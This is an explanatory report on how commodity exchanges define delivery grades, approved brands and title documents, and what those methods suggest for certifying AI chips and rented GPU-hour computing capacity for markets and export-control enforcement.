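# Commodity delivery standards and approved brands as a model for certifying AI chips and computing capacity

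## How exchanges make goods interchangeable, and why AI chips raise the same problem

A commodity exchange is a market where members trade standard contracts for goods such as wheat, copper or gold, mostly without inspecting the goods. This is possible because the exchange specifies in advance what a seller may deliver. A written description, called the delivery standard or grade, defines the required quality, and an approved warehouse stores the goods and issues a document that carries title to them. A buyer who trusts these arrangements has little need to trust the seller. Goods traded this way are fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another.

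AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems, are also traded between strangers who cannot easily inspect them. Governments have an interest in the chips too, often without being party to the sale. The question is whether the methods that let a stranger rely on a bar of copper could certify the identity, quality and location of an AI chip, or of rented computing capacity, well enough for a government to act on the certificate.

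### From sacks to receipts

In the 1840s, farmers and country merchants sent wheat to market in sacks. William Cronon explains in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), a history of Chicago and the farmland it served, that the sacks kept each farm's grain separate all the way to the mill, so a buyer could examine a sample, judge how plump and clean the wheat was, and name a price for that lot. The shipper owned the grain until the final sale and bore the loss if it spoiled or the boat sank.

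Railways and the steam-powered grain elevator ended this. An elevator was a tall warehouse with many bins. A belt of buckets lifted loose grain to the top and tipped it into a scale, and the grain then went down a chute into one of the bins. The elevator could not handle sacks. By 1857 Chicago had a dozen elevators with room for more than four million bushels, and moving a bushel from railway car to ship cost half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where men still carried sacks on their backs. But a half-filled bin wasted capital, so the operators wanted to mix different owners' wheat. Once they did, no farmer could get back the same wheat he had brought.

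In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a merchants' association founded in 1848, named three categories of wheat (white winter, red winter and spring) and set a quality standard for each. An elevator could then give a depositor a receipt for an equal quantity of the same grade instead of a claim on the original grain. Anyone who held the receipt could collect the wheat, so owners could sell wheat by passing on the receipt, even dozens of times, while the grain stayed in its bin. Cronon likens the elevator to a bank and its receipts to banknotes.

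These first grades were too coarse. Each elevator more or less applied its own rules, and farmers saw that dirty wheat sold for about as much as clean wheat. Some added oats, rye or chaff to make it heavier. Chicago wheat got such a bad reputation in New York that merchants passed it off as "Milwaukee Club", the best wheat from Wisconsin. One newspaper estimated that they were selling four times as much "Milwaukee Club" as Wisconsin farmers had grown.

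The Board responded by splitting spring wheat into three grades in 1857 and adding a "Rejected" category in 1858. By 1860 it recognised ten grades of wheat. It also appointed an inspector, who later got assistants, and persuaded the elevator operators to let them check the bins. A state charter of 1859 made the inspectors' judgments binding on members. The grade definitions still left room for argument. No. 1 white winter, for example, had to be "plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", and people could honestly disagree about what counted as plump. Some inspectors were also corrupt. According to Cronon, the system held anyway because most members both bought and sold, so the Board as a body gained nothing by grading in favour of buyers or sellers.

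Because people outside Chicago knew the city's grades, a dealer in New York could order five thousand bushels of Chicago No. 2 spring wheat by telegraph without asking for a sample.

### Futures, delivery and cash settlement

The telegraph and the grades together popularized an old kind of contract in which the seller promised grain "to arrive" by a certain date at a certain price. The Board adopted its first formal rules for futures in 1865. A futures contract is a promise to deliver a fixed quantity of a stated grade at a stated time and place. The exchange sets those terms, and traders negotiate only the price and the number of contracts.

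A contract that runs to its end date can end in physical delivery or cash settlement. In physical delivery, the seller hands over the good, in practice by handing over the title document, and the buyer pays. In cash settlement, only money changes hands. Cronon gives an example in which Jones has sold Smith 10,000 bushels of wheat at 70 cents a bushel for delivery at the end of June. If the market price is 68 cents that day, Smith can pay Jones $200, which leaves both men in the same financial position as delivery would have. Many modern contracts allow only cash settlement, which depends on a published price that nobody can easily distort.

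Most futures contracts do not end in delivery. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes in *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* a farmer near Topeka, Kansas, who sells Chicago wheat futures to protect against a fall in price. Hauling wheat to the nearest delivery point, St. Louis, makes no sense, so the farmer buys the contracts back before they fall due and sells the crop locally. Such trading grew quickly. In 1875 the *Chicago Tribune* put the city's trade in physical grain at about $200 million and its trade in futures at $2 billion.

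The right to deliver keeps futures prices from drifting away from the price of real grain, even when hardly anyone uses it. CME Group's *Learn about Grain Convergence*, a lesson from the company that now owns the Board of Trade, explains how. If wheat futures near their end date cost more than wheat in the elevator, a warehouse owner can buy the grain, sell futures and deliver the grain against them at a profit. The buying raises the price of grain and the selling lowers the price of futures until the gap closes. If futures are cheaper, a trader can buy them, take delivery and sell the grain.

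In June 1868 a group of Chicago traders bought futures on nearly a million bushels of No. 2 spring wheat and kept the physical wheat off the market, so people who had sold wheat they did not own had to buy it from them. The price was $2.20 a bushel five minutes before the contracts expired, but five minutes afterwards sellers were offering the same wheat at $1.85 and finding no buyers. The Chicago Board of Trade banned such "corners" that October, according to the CFTC's chronology *US Futures Trading and Regulation Before the Creation of the CFTC*.

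During the squeeze, No. 2 wheat cost more than the better No. 1, so desperate sellers bought No. 1 and had it graded down. Because the contract called for a particular grade, that grade had become worth more than the quality it stood for. The same could happen with chips if export licences depended on a certificate.

### The four parts of the system

Chicago's grain came from many farms, so the Board had to inspect it lot by lot. Metal comes from far fewer smelters and refineries, so a metal exchange can also approve the producers. The London Metal Exchange (LME) accepts metal only from producers that have registered an approved brand with it, after tests and a review of the business. The metal must also enter a licensed warehouse before anyone can issue a warrant, the LME's term for the document of title to a specific lot.

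The modern system therefore has four parts: a written grade, an approved maker, a test, and an approved store that issues a title document. Chips look more like metal than grain in that a certifier would have only a short list of makers to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them.

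### Chips, clusters and rented capacity

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to perform the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplications and additions, in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics, and Nvidia is the leading maker. A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and a power supply. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to share one job, such as training a large model. Clusters can contain thousands of chips, and a site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 10 megawatts.

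Many people who use AI chips rent them from a cloud provider, which keeps the hardware in its own data centre and sells access by time. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, meaning exclusive use of one GPU of a stated model for one hour. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), which covers futures for computing capacity, describes the underlying good as access to hardware that the purchaser does not own, and gives an hour on Nvidia's B200 chip as an example.

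A certifier might face two quite different goods: the chip and an hour of computing capacity. The chip is an object that people can count, seal and lock up. It may reach its owner directly from Nvidia, through a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or through a distributor and then one of many small resellers around the world. An hour of capacity is more like electricity, because nobody can store it and it is lost if no customer uses it.

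### Why governments want to know

Export controls are the most immediate reason to certify AI chips. The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get round the restrictions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides enforcement into checking where the chips are, who has acquired or gained access to them, and what that party is doing with them. These checks get harder after the first sale because the buyer can resell the chips or build them into a larger cluster.

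Congress is close to making some such check compulsory. The House committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government a year to require a mechanism on exported chips for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Site audits or location signals could satisfy this requirement. In November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has not yet passed the package. Beijing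 had already denounced the plan in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow, 2026), which suggests how China might respond to a certificate backed only by Washington.

Safety rules give governments another reason to measure what chips can do. A law or treaty against dangerous AI development needs some measure of who could carry it out. One common measure is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. To apply it, a regulator has to know both how many chips there are in a given collection and what they can do. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors verify that chips are not being used for prohibited training. If the inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off and prove that they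 stayed off.

Present knowledge falls well short of this, especially about which buildings hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the sites it had identified held only 15% of the total. Its survey focused on large facilities and relied on public sources, so a government with legal powers could do better.

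### What a certificate can assert

A certificate can cover an item's identity, quality or custody, and each requires different evidence. A certificate of identity states what an item is and who made it, such as copper from a particular smelter or a B200 with a particular serial number. A certificate of quality states how well the item meets a standard, such as the purity of the copper or the speed of the chip under load. A certificate of custody, such as a warehouse's title document, states where the item is and who holds it. Proof of one does not establish the others, since a genuine chip may be faulty, or may work perfectly but be in the wrong country.

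The commodity system doesn't cover a fourth matter, which is what the holder does with the item. The LME doesn't consider whether its copper ends up in wiring or in shell casings. Governments care what a cluster is computing, and to check that they would need methods that exchanges don't have.

Even for the claims that exchanges do certify, chips bring two difficulties, the first of which is variety. Ten grades were enough for Chicago wheat, which inspectors sorted by a few traits they could see or weigh. The value of a GPU-hour depends on the chip model, its memory, the network around it and the provider that runs it, and older models soon rank lower as newer ones arrive. The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing capacity may still lack the fungibility and standardisation that a futures market needs. Variety is a bigger problem for traders than for governments, because a trader needs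 a grade broad enough to have many sellers, while an export official can work with a long list of narrow descriptions if each one is accurate.

Tampering is the harder of the two for governments. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that, to deceive inspectors, the scheme replaced the missing servers with dummies bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who relied on the stickers would have certified that the servers were still in place after they had left the country.

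The Illinois farmer who mixed chaff into his wheat was cheating the buyer, who had every reason to complain. When chips are diverted, the seller and the buyer may both want to fool the inspector, and the loser is a government that took no part in the sale. The Board of Trade could count on members on both sides of the market to want honest grades, but a chip certifier would often have no support from either the buyer or the seller.

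## The written grade: what a seller may deliver

Certifying a chip requires a written standard for what passes. Commodity exchanges set out their standards in a contract specification. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the terms of a futures contract, including the quality standards, the quantity, and any premium or discount for goods that differ from the standard. The par grade is the one a seller may deliver at exactly the contract price. For other permitted grades, the exchange adds a fixed sum to that price (a premium) or subtracts one (a discount).

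### Copper, wheat and gold

The LME's *Special Contract Rules for Metals* define copper Grade A in a few lines. The metal must be refined electrolytic copper within the chemical limits of one of three published standards (British, Chinese or American). It must come as full plate cathodes, the flat sheets that a refinery produces, and it must belong to a brand on the LME's approved list. A lot weighs 25 tonnes, give or take 2%, and contains a single brand, strapped in bundles of no more than 4 tonnes. The rules set no premiums or discounts for copper, so all cathodes that qualify are delivered at the full price.

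The LME takes its chemical specifications from standards bodies and rarely checks that metal meets them, so in practice the buyer relies mostly on the brand. For copper, it has not required a certificate of analysis, which lists the impurities in a particular lot, although many producers issue one. Draft amendments would require an electronic certificate with each lot from a date the LME has yet to set. The LME can order tests on copper already in a warehouse, but only if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion and sees a risk of disruption to its market.

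The Chicago wheat contract is more permissive. CME Group's *Chapter 14 Wheat Futures* sets the contract size at 5,000 bushels and the par grade at No. 2 wheat of any of four classes, including soft red winter. No. 1 wheat of these classes earns 3 cents a bushel more. Wheat with more than 13.5% moisture cannot be delivered, even at a discount. The exchange takes its grades from the US Department of Agriculture, whose standards sort wheat mainly by the weight of a measured bushel, the share of damaged kernels and the amount of foreign material. A trained inspector can check all three quickly using scales, sieves and visual inspection.

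Vomitoxin, a poison produced by a fungus that infects wheat in wet weather, costs more to test for. Sellers may deliver wheat with up to 2 parts per million (ppm) at the contract price and wheat with up to 3 ppm at 20 cents less, but nothing above 3 ppm. The exchange doesn't require a test of every load, but a buyer who takes delivery can request one at their own expense.

Chicago's rules treat location the same way as quality. A seller who delivers from the Mississippi River gets 20 cents a bushel more than one who delivers from Chicago, and a seller in northwest Ohio gets 10 cents less.

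Dealers in London trade gold with each other, and their trade body, the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), sets the standard for a bar. LBMA's *Technical Specifications* require a bar to contain between 350 and 430 troy ounces of pure gold and to be at least 995.0 parts per thousand pure. The bar must carry a serial number, the refiner's stamp, its purity, and the month and year of manufacture. The refiner must stamp or punch these marks and may not engrave them with a laser. LBMA also regulates appearance, partly because water can collect in cracks and holes, where it distorts the weight and can cause an explosion during melting. The manager of the receiving vault makes the final decision and can refuse a bar that an independent inspector has passed.

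The standard for gold bars can allow such a wide range of weights because buyers pay by the fine ounce. The number of fine ounces in a bar is its weight multiplied by its purity, so the buyer of a 400-ounce bar at 995.0 pays for 398. Gold therefore needs no schedule of premiums for purer bars.

### What a grade leaves out

Grain buyers care about far more properties than Chicago's grade covers. Cargill's *Ohio SRW 2025 Discount Sheet* (2025), a price list from a large grain merchant for soft red winter wheat, lowers the price for broken kernels, garlic, insects and low bushel weight, the last in half-pound steps. The discount is 10 cents a bushel for wheat with light smut, a fungal disease, and 20 cents for smutty wheat. Cargill can price all of this because it can inspect each truckload when the farmer delivers it. Futures traders have no particular load to inspect, and each extra property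 would give them another test to pay for and argue about. So the exchange keeps the few properties that are cheap to test and matter to most buyers.

Those properties depend on who is buying. Chicago's rules don't include protein, which strongly affects whether flour makes good bread. Kansas City's contract is for hard red winter wheat, a bread wheat, and sets protein minimums. World Grain's *KCBT HRW wheat futures contract changes approved* describes warehouse receipts that guarantee at least 10.5% or 11% protein.

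Sellers are paid nothing extra for copper that is purer than the standard requires, and the grade does not depend on the emissions from making it. The LME's draft rules would require an emissions form for newly made aluminium but not for copper. The gold specification does not state what the other five parts per thousand of a bar may be.

A written grade can omit a property that later becomes important. In 2000 traders asked whether they could deliver StarLink, a genetically engineered corn that US regulators had approved for animal feed but not for human food. The Chicago Board of Trade's notice *Corn Futures Delivery Specifications* (2000) cited the rule that adopts the Department of Agriculture's grades. Those grades sort corn by weight, damage and broken or foreign material, and StarLink can score perfectly on all of them. A grade for AI chips would run the same risk if it recorded only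 arithmetic speed, for example, and a later safety rule depended on memory or networking.

### The cheapest version sets the price

When a contract permits several versions of a good, the seller chooses which one to deliver. Suppose the futures price at the end of the contract is F. Version i sells for Sᵢ in the ordinary market and carries a premium dᵢ, which is negative for a discount. The seller receives F + dᵢ and gives up goods worth Sᵢ, so the gain is:

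F + dᵢ − Sᵢ = F − (Sᵢ − dᵢ)

F is the same whichever version the seller picks, so the seller does best by delivering the version with the lowest Sᵢ − dᵢ, which traders call the cheapest to deliver.

The futures price tends to that lowest value, because the trading that keeps futures close to the price of real grain works through the cheapest version. A trader who buys futures and waits for delivery cannot choose what arrives, but has no need to if F is below the lowest Sᵢ − dᵢ, since every version is then worth more than F plus its premium. Leaving aside the costs of making delivery, the result near the end of the contract is:

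F ≈ the lowest Sᵢ − dᵢ

The following example uses Chicago's actual premium and discount with invented market prices, before and after an outbreak of the fungus.

| Version of wheat | Premium or discount (d) | Price before (S) | S − d before | Price after (S) | S − d after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 1, up to 2 ppm vomitoxin | +$0.03 | $5.56 | $5.53 | $5.64 | $5.61 |
| No. 2, up to 2 ppm | 0 | $5.50 | **$5.50** | $5.60 | $5.60 |
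| No. 2, up to 3 ppm | −$0.20 | $5.35 | $5.55 | $5.20 | **$5.40** |

Before the outbreak, clean No. 2 wheat is the cheapest to deliver and futures trade at $5.50. Afterwards millers bid up the price of clean wheat to $5.60, and 3 ppm wheat sells for 40 cents less, at $5.20. The exchange still deducts only 20 cents for 3 ppm wheat, so every seller delivers it and futures fall to $5.40. A miller who bought futures at $5.50 to guard against a rise in the price of wheat loses 10 cents a bushel on the futures and pays 10 cents more for clean wheat, so the hedge doubles the loss from 10 cents to 20. With a 40-cent discount, futures would have risen to $5.60 and the miller's gain on them would have offset the higher price of clean wheat.

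A discount can also be too large. If the discount were 60 cents, nobody would deliver the 3 ppm wheat. That would in effect exclude it from the contract and leave sellers with less wheat to deliver.

The Chicago exchange has had trouble setting this discount. CME Group announced in its *Reminder* (2010) that from 1 September 2011 the limit for par wheat would drop from 3 ppm to 2 ppm, with discounts of 12 cents for 3 ppm wheat and 24 cents for 4 ppm. Two days before the change, CBOT (2011) told the CFTC that it intended to raise the discount for 3 ppm wheat to 20 cents and stop accepting 4 ppm wheat. CME Group said the change was meant to ensure that the wheat was good enough for ordinary commerce and that there was enough of it to deliver, but these aims conflict.

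The new terms began with the September 2013 contract, two years after the filing. The earlier change had taken almost three years from its first announcement. Exchanges have reason to move slowly, because a new grade changes the value of contracts that traders already hold for later months. Such a timetable would be less suitable for AI chips, because a leading chip can become a middling one in two years.

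Market discounts can change much faster. The Poultry Site's *Weekly Review* (2009) reported that on 4 December local buyers in Ohio were bidding 63 to 89 cents a bushel below December futures, while those in southern Illinois were bidding $1.08 to $2.02 below. The review suggested that vomitoxin in the Illinois crop might explain the weak bids there. If so, buyers were discounting the wheat by far more than 12 or 24 cents, although some of it may have been too toxic to deliver.

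The Ohio bids point to a different problem, which the formula above does not capture. *Poor Convergence Performance of CBOT Corn, Soybean and Wheat Futures Contracts*, which covers prices up to March 2009, found that wheat futures were at times $1 a bushel above cash prices even at the delivery points. A discount that is too small makes futures cheap compared with clean wheat, so it cannot explain this gap.

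A well-written grade can still produce a bad price if the terms attached to the delivery certificate are wrong. In Chicago, the seller delivers a certificate for wheat, and the holder can delay collecting the grain by paying a daily storage charge, which the exchange caps. When the cap was below the real cost of storage, the certificate was worth more than the grain because it included a right to cheap storage. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service links the price gaps of 2005 to 2011 to contract design and market conditions, and lists aligning storage rates with actual costs as one of the remedies. The cap now moves by formula. It rises by a tenth of a cent per bushel per day when the price gap between one contract and the next averages at least 80% of the full cost of interest and storage, and falls by the same amount when the average is 50% or less.

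### A certificate guarantees the worst item that passes

A futures buyer has to assume that the seller will deliver the cheapest version the contract permits, because owners of better goods will sell them wherever quality earns more. If millers pay 6 cents extra for No. 1 wheat and the contract pays 3, sellers won't deliver No. 1 wheat. Anyone who relies on a certificate without seeing the item is in much the same position, since the certificate guarantees only that the item is no worse than the worst one that passes.

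Sellers can also bring good items down to the limit. Chicago's vomitoxin rule applies to the average of a load, so an elevator can mix two bushels at 1 ppm with one bushel at 4 ppm to get three bushels at the 2 ppm limit. The contract excludes 4 ppm wheat, yet all three bushels now pass at full price. The buyer gets wheat that meets the contract, but none of it is as clean as the first two bushels were. As more sellers do this, the average quality of delivered wheat falls towards the limit.

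Sellers do not inevitably drift toward the minimum grade. The London standard for gold bars gives refiners little reason to aim for its minimum purity of 995.0 parts per thousand, because a refiner who stops there is paid for less gold than one who refines to 999.9. This works because a bar's value depends almost entirely on one measurement, the weight of pure gold it contains. AI chips have no equivalent measurement, but a certificate could still report several measurements instead of only a pass.

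A minimum grade is useful to buyers, who want to know that a chip performs at least to a certain level, but it is often not what governments need. Officials who enforce an export limit, or inspectors who apply a compute threshold, need to know the most a chip can do. A maximum grade would also cause drift, since makers who wanted to sell abroad would have reason to design chips that fall just short of it. A certificate for both buyers and governments would have to give the measured performance, or at least an upper and a lower bound.

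### Manipulation and deliverable supply

A badly chosen grade can also let one trader dictate the price. Under US law, a regulated exchange may list only futures contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", as the CFTC explains in its request for comment on computing capacity. Before trading in a new contract starts, the exchange must submit the terms to the CFTC and either certify that the contract meets the legal requirements or ask for approval. The test applies to the contract's design, so a contract can fail before anyone has tried to manipulate it. The CFTC first issued guidance on contract design in 1975, as one of its earliest acts.

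A contract that ends in physical delivery depends heavily on its deliverable supply. CBOT's *Analysis of Deliverable Supply* (2016) quotes the CFTC's definition, which covers goods at the delivery points during the delivery period that meet the specification, that sellers can readily obtain, and that buyers could resell at market value through normal channels. Wheat in a barn in western Kansas does not count, nor does wheat in Toledo already promised to a mill.

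This leaves a small fraction of the crop deliverable. CME Group's *CBOT Wheat Deliverable Supply Analysis*, which used data from 2012 to 2014, estimated the deliverable supply at 58.21 million bushels, enough for 11,642 contracts. The past season's US wheat harvest was 2.135 billion bushels, so less than 3% of a year's wheat could be delivered against the futures contract.

In a squeeze, one trader holds contracts for more wheat than sellers can find, so some sellers cannot deliver and have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the trader names. A squeeze becomes a corner when the trader has also bought up the physical wheat, as the Chicago group did in June 1868. Exchanges therefore limit how many contracts one trader may hold as delivery approaches. The wheat limit in the same analysis was 600 contracts, or about 5% of the deliverable supply, while in the much smaller oats market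 600 contracts came to 20%. Federal rules, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also require an exchange to monitor whether the deliverable supply is adequate and, where it can find out, who owns it.

The other defence against a squeeze is a wider grade. By the cheapest-to-deliver formula, the futures price cannot stay above Sᵢ − dᵢ for any version that sellers can get to a delivery point, so each permitted version limits how far a squeeze can raise the price. Under today's rules, the sellers caught in the 1868 corner could have delivered No. 1 wheat as it was and collected an extra 3 cents.

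Chicago admits other classes of wheat for the same reason. Suppose soft red winter wheat sells for $5.50 and spring wheat for $7. Nobody would deliver spring wheat at par in a normal month, but the option to deliver it would cap the price in a squeeze at about $7, if enough of it could reach the delivery points in time. *Changes to CBOT Wheat Futures* (Downey, 2012) notified the CFTC that the exchange would extend this arrangement to St. Louis. According to CME Group, traders expected the other classes to be delivered only if soft red winter wheat ran short.

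The LME widened its zinc contract in 2023 to admit jumbos, a shape it had previously left out. The LME's *Special Contracts Rules* (2023) explain that jumbos had grown to about half the market for the contract's grade of zinc. The LME picked only one standard jumbo shape, one that customers in all the main zinc-consuming regions could use.

Each version added to the grade gives sellers another chance to profit from a wrong discount and makes the futures price a poorer guide to the value of any one version. An exchange has to make the grade wide enough to defeat a corner but narrow enough that buyers will still accept what sellers deliver.

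A cash-settled contract still needs a grade, even though no goods are delivered. Under the CFTC's guidance, the settlement price for such a contract should be reliable, public and timely, and should come from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate. The agency expects most futures on computing capacity to settle in cash at first. The written grade would then determine which rentals count towards the price.

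## Writing a grade for computing capacity

Several exchanges designed futures on AI computing capacity in 2026, and the grades in their contracts are very short. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), a notice of 11 August, gives the terms of contracts on Nvidia's H100 chip and the newer B200. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip rented continuously for an average month (365 days × 24 hours ÷ 12). Traders quote the price in dollars per GPU-hour, so a one-cent move is worth $7.30 per contract. At $3 an hour, a contract would cover $2,190 of rent.

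Buyers and sellers settle these contracts in cash after the last business day of the month, without exchanging any chip time. The settlement is based on an index of rental prices from Silicon Data, a market-data firm. In its notice, CME describes the good only by chip model. Silicon Data's rules on which rentals to count and how to adjust them define the rest of the grade.

### Whose prices count

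*The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the new market by the law firm Cahill, describes several rival ways of calculating a price. Silicon Data collects prices from the largest cloud companies, smaller providers that specialise in GPUs, and private rental platforms, then standardises them for rental length and size. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), another large exchange operator, announced futures on an index from the firm Ornn, which counts only completed rentals. In July ICE also announced a plan for futures on an index from NATIVX, which adjusts quoted prices for regional differences in electricity costs.

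The prediction market Kalshi publishes compute prices for future months, derived from trading in its own weekly and monthly contracts. These prices reflect what its traders expect, which may differ from what anyone has paid for a GPU.

Completed rentals are harder to fake than quotes, because a provider can change a quote freely. But an index can include only the rentals its publisher can see. The CFTC understands that private agreements, which the parties rarely disclose, account for most of the market's value. Silicon Data's broader range of data should cover more of the market, but it requires more adjustment and therefore more judgment.

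NATIVX's adjustment probably removes only a small part of the variation. An H100 site draws about one kilowatt per chip, so a regional difference of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour changes the cost of supplying a GPU-hour by about 5 cents, less than 2% of a $3 rental.

### The regulator's doubts

US law defines a commodity broadly enough to include a GPU-hour. According to Cahill, the definition covers "all services, rights, and interests" in which people deal for future delivery. The test for manipulation is harder to pass, and for a cash-settled contract the result depends mostly on the index.

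In its 19 August request for comment, the CFTC expressed doubts about the fungibility and standardisation of computing capacity, and took the preliminary view that the market may also lack liquidity. Most prices come from private two-party deals, and dominant companies may have enough pricing power to distort the market. Prices also vary widely by provider, region and type of contract. The agency thinks a workable market would probably have to standardise these variables in both the index and the terms for any physical delivery.

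It asks what share of rentals takes place at published prices, and whether a contract should settle on data that the agency might be unable to observe or verify. It also asks about providers whose own posted rates feed an index. A grain merchant had to buy wheat to push up its price, but such a provider could buy futures and then push up the index by raising its posted rate or moving capacity away from a platform that the index counts.

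CME had planned to start trading on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra review normal for a new derivatives market. In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained that CME faced a long review while Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

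The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Ornn recommended in its response that the agency apply existing law through broad principles (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). A policy group linked to the crypto exchange Hyperliquid wanted the agency to set standards for settlement benchmarks and market surveillance, and to allow perpetual futures, which have no end date, case by case (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*). Both respondents would benefit if trading started early. The November deadline appears to have passed without a public decision on CME's contracts.

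People in the industry disagree about why rental prices vary so much. Li says that companies pay very different prices for the same GPU capacity because they have no benchmark. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* quotes Kelly Littlepage, the founder of the trading firm OneChronos, as saying that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity". If Li is right, a published index should bring prices closer together, but if Littlepage is right, buyers are paying different prices for different goods and an index only averages them. Both have a commercial interest in the question, since Li's firm publishes such an index and Littlepage's is seeking approval for a marketplace built around the differences between orders. Comparing prices for rentals that meet the same specification would help settle the matter, but someone has to write that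 specification first.

### What one H100-hour leaves open

Brett Harrison runs Architect, an exchange group that plans its own compute futures. He concedes that an "H100 hour" could be many different goods, depending on factors such as the type of board, whether the customer reserved the chip or rented it at the spot price, whether the provider is a giant cloud company or a GPU specialist, and whether the site is in the United States or Asia (Markets Media, *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*, 2026).

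The H100 name covers two main types of board. An SXM board plugs into a base that connects several GPUs, usually eight, directly to each other at high speed. A PCIe board fits a standard slot in an ordinary server and has slower memory and a lower power limit.

A chip's name also leaves out the network between servers and the size of the cluster. A company that trains a large model may need a thousand GPUs in one building on a fast network. A thousand GPUs scattered among small providers would be useless to it, even if every chip were perfect. Reliability also matters more to that company, because one failed server can interrupt the whole job. Contract length matters too, since an hour that a customer can cancel at any time is a different purchase from an hour of a two-year commitment.

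SF Compute, a marketplace for rented clusters, specifies most of these things in its *Cluster Requirements*. The company accepts only the SXM version of the H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip and eight chips per server. The document lists approved server models from Dell and Supermicro, and the company accepts others after review. Each server needs at least a terabyte of ordinary memory and a 400-gigabit network connection for every GPU. The site must have backup generators and two separate internet routes, and staff must respond to a problem within 30 minutes.

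To check the supplier's claims, SF Compute requires the cluster to pass tests that run for up to a day on each server and then, by default, for another 48 hours on the whole cluster. For example, every network port must reach at least 95% of its rated speed. The customer then receives an inventory of the hardware and a signed acceptance certificate that cites the version of the requirements in force.

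This is a delivery grade, and it is far longer than the one for copper. It is practical because SF Compute deals with suppliers one at a time and can spend days testing each cluster. Some of it still depends on judgment. Requirements are either "core" or "nice-to-have", and SF Compute may accept a cluster that misses a nice-to-have requirement as a trade-off, without any fixed discount. Individual contracts set any uptime guarantees. Suppliers have to state where the data centre is, but no rule limits which countries qualify.

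SF Compute can also change its grade without altering existing contracts, because each version of the document is permanent and each contract cites one version. Chicago's wheat exchange protects holders of existing contracts by giving years of notice before a change. A marketplace for individual rentals can publish a new version at any time because it doesn't need thousands of traders to hold interchangeable contracts for the same month.

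### Two boards under one name

If an exchange listed a physically delivered contract for H100-hours and let the seller choose the board, the futures price would follow the board that was cheapest to deliver. The prices below are invented.

| Situation | SXM rent per hour | PCIe rent per hour | Discount for PCIe | Futures price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discount | $3.00 | $2.40 | 0 | $2.40 |
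| Discount matches the market | $3.00 | $2.40 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| Demand for training rises | $3.50 | $2.40 | $0.60 | $3.00 |

With no discount, every seller delivers PCIe boards, and the "H100" price is a PCIe price. A 60-cent discount fixes this until demand for large training clusters raises SXM rents. Sellers then go back to delivering PCIe boards, and the futures price stays at $3.00. A company that bought futures to hedge against higher SXM rents pays an extra 50 cents an hour per chip, or $365 a month, and gains nothing on the futures.

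The board is only one of the seller's choices. Unless the contract fixed the others, the seller would also pick the cheapest region, the slowest network and the least reliable provider.

Cash settlement takes the choice away from the seller, but a change in the mix of boards rented can move the index even when rents stay the same. If SXM boards make up 80% of the rentals in a simple average, the index in the first row of the table is 0.8 × $3.00 + 0.2 × $2.40 = $2.88. If their share falls to half at the same rents, the index drops to $2.70 and the buyer of one futures contract loses $131.40. An index publisher can prevent this by tracking the two types of board separately or by adding a fixed amount to PCIe prices, which amounts to a premium and discount schedule.

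SF Compute excludes PCIe boards altogether, which has little downside for a marketplace. A futures exchange that did the same would have a more accurate price but a smaller deliverable supply, which would make its contract easier to squeeze.

### Swapping futures for real capacity

Architect proposes to let buyers and providers settle the details themselves. Its ComputeConnect service is an exchange-for-physical network, where traders can exchange futures positions for real GPU capacity from a provider. In Cahill's example, a buyer acquires H200 futures six months ahead. As the date approaches, the buyer swaps them for a commitment that specifies the cluster size, location, network and dates. The buyer and provider negotiate a price above or below the futures price to reflect those terms.

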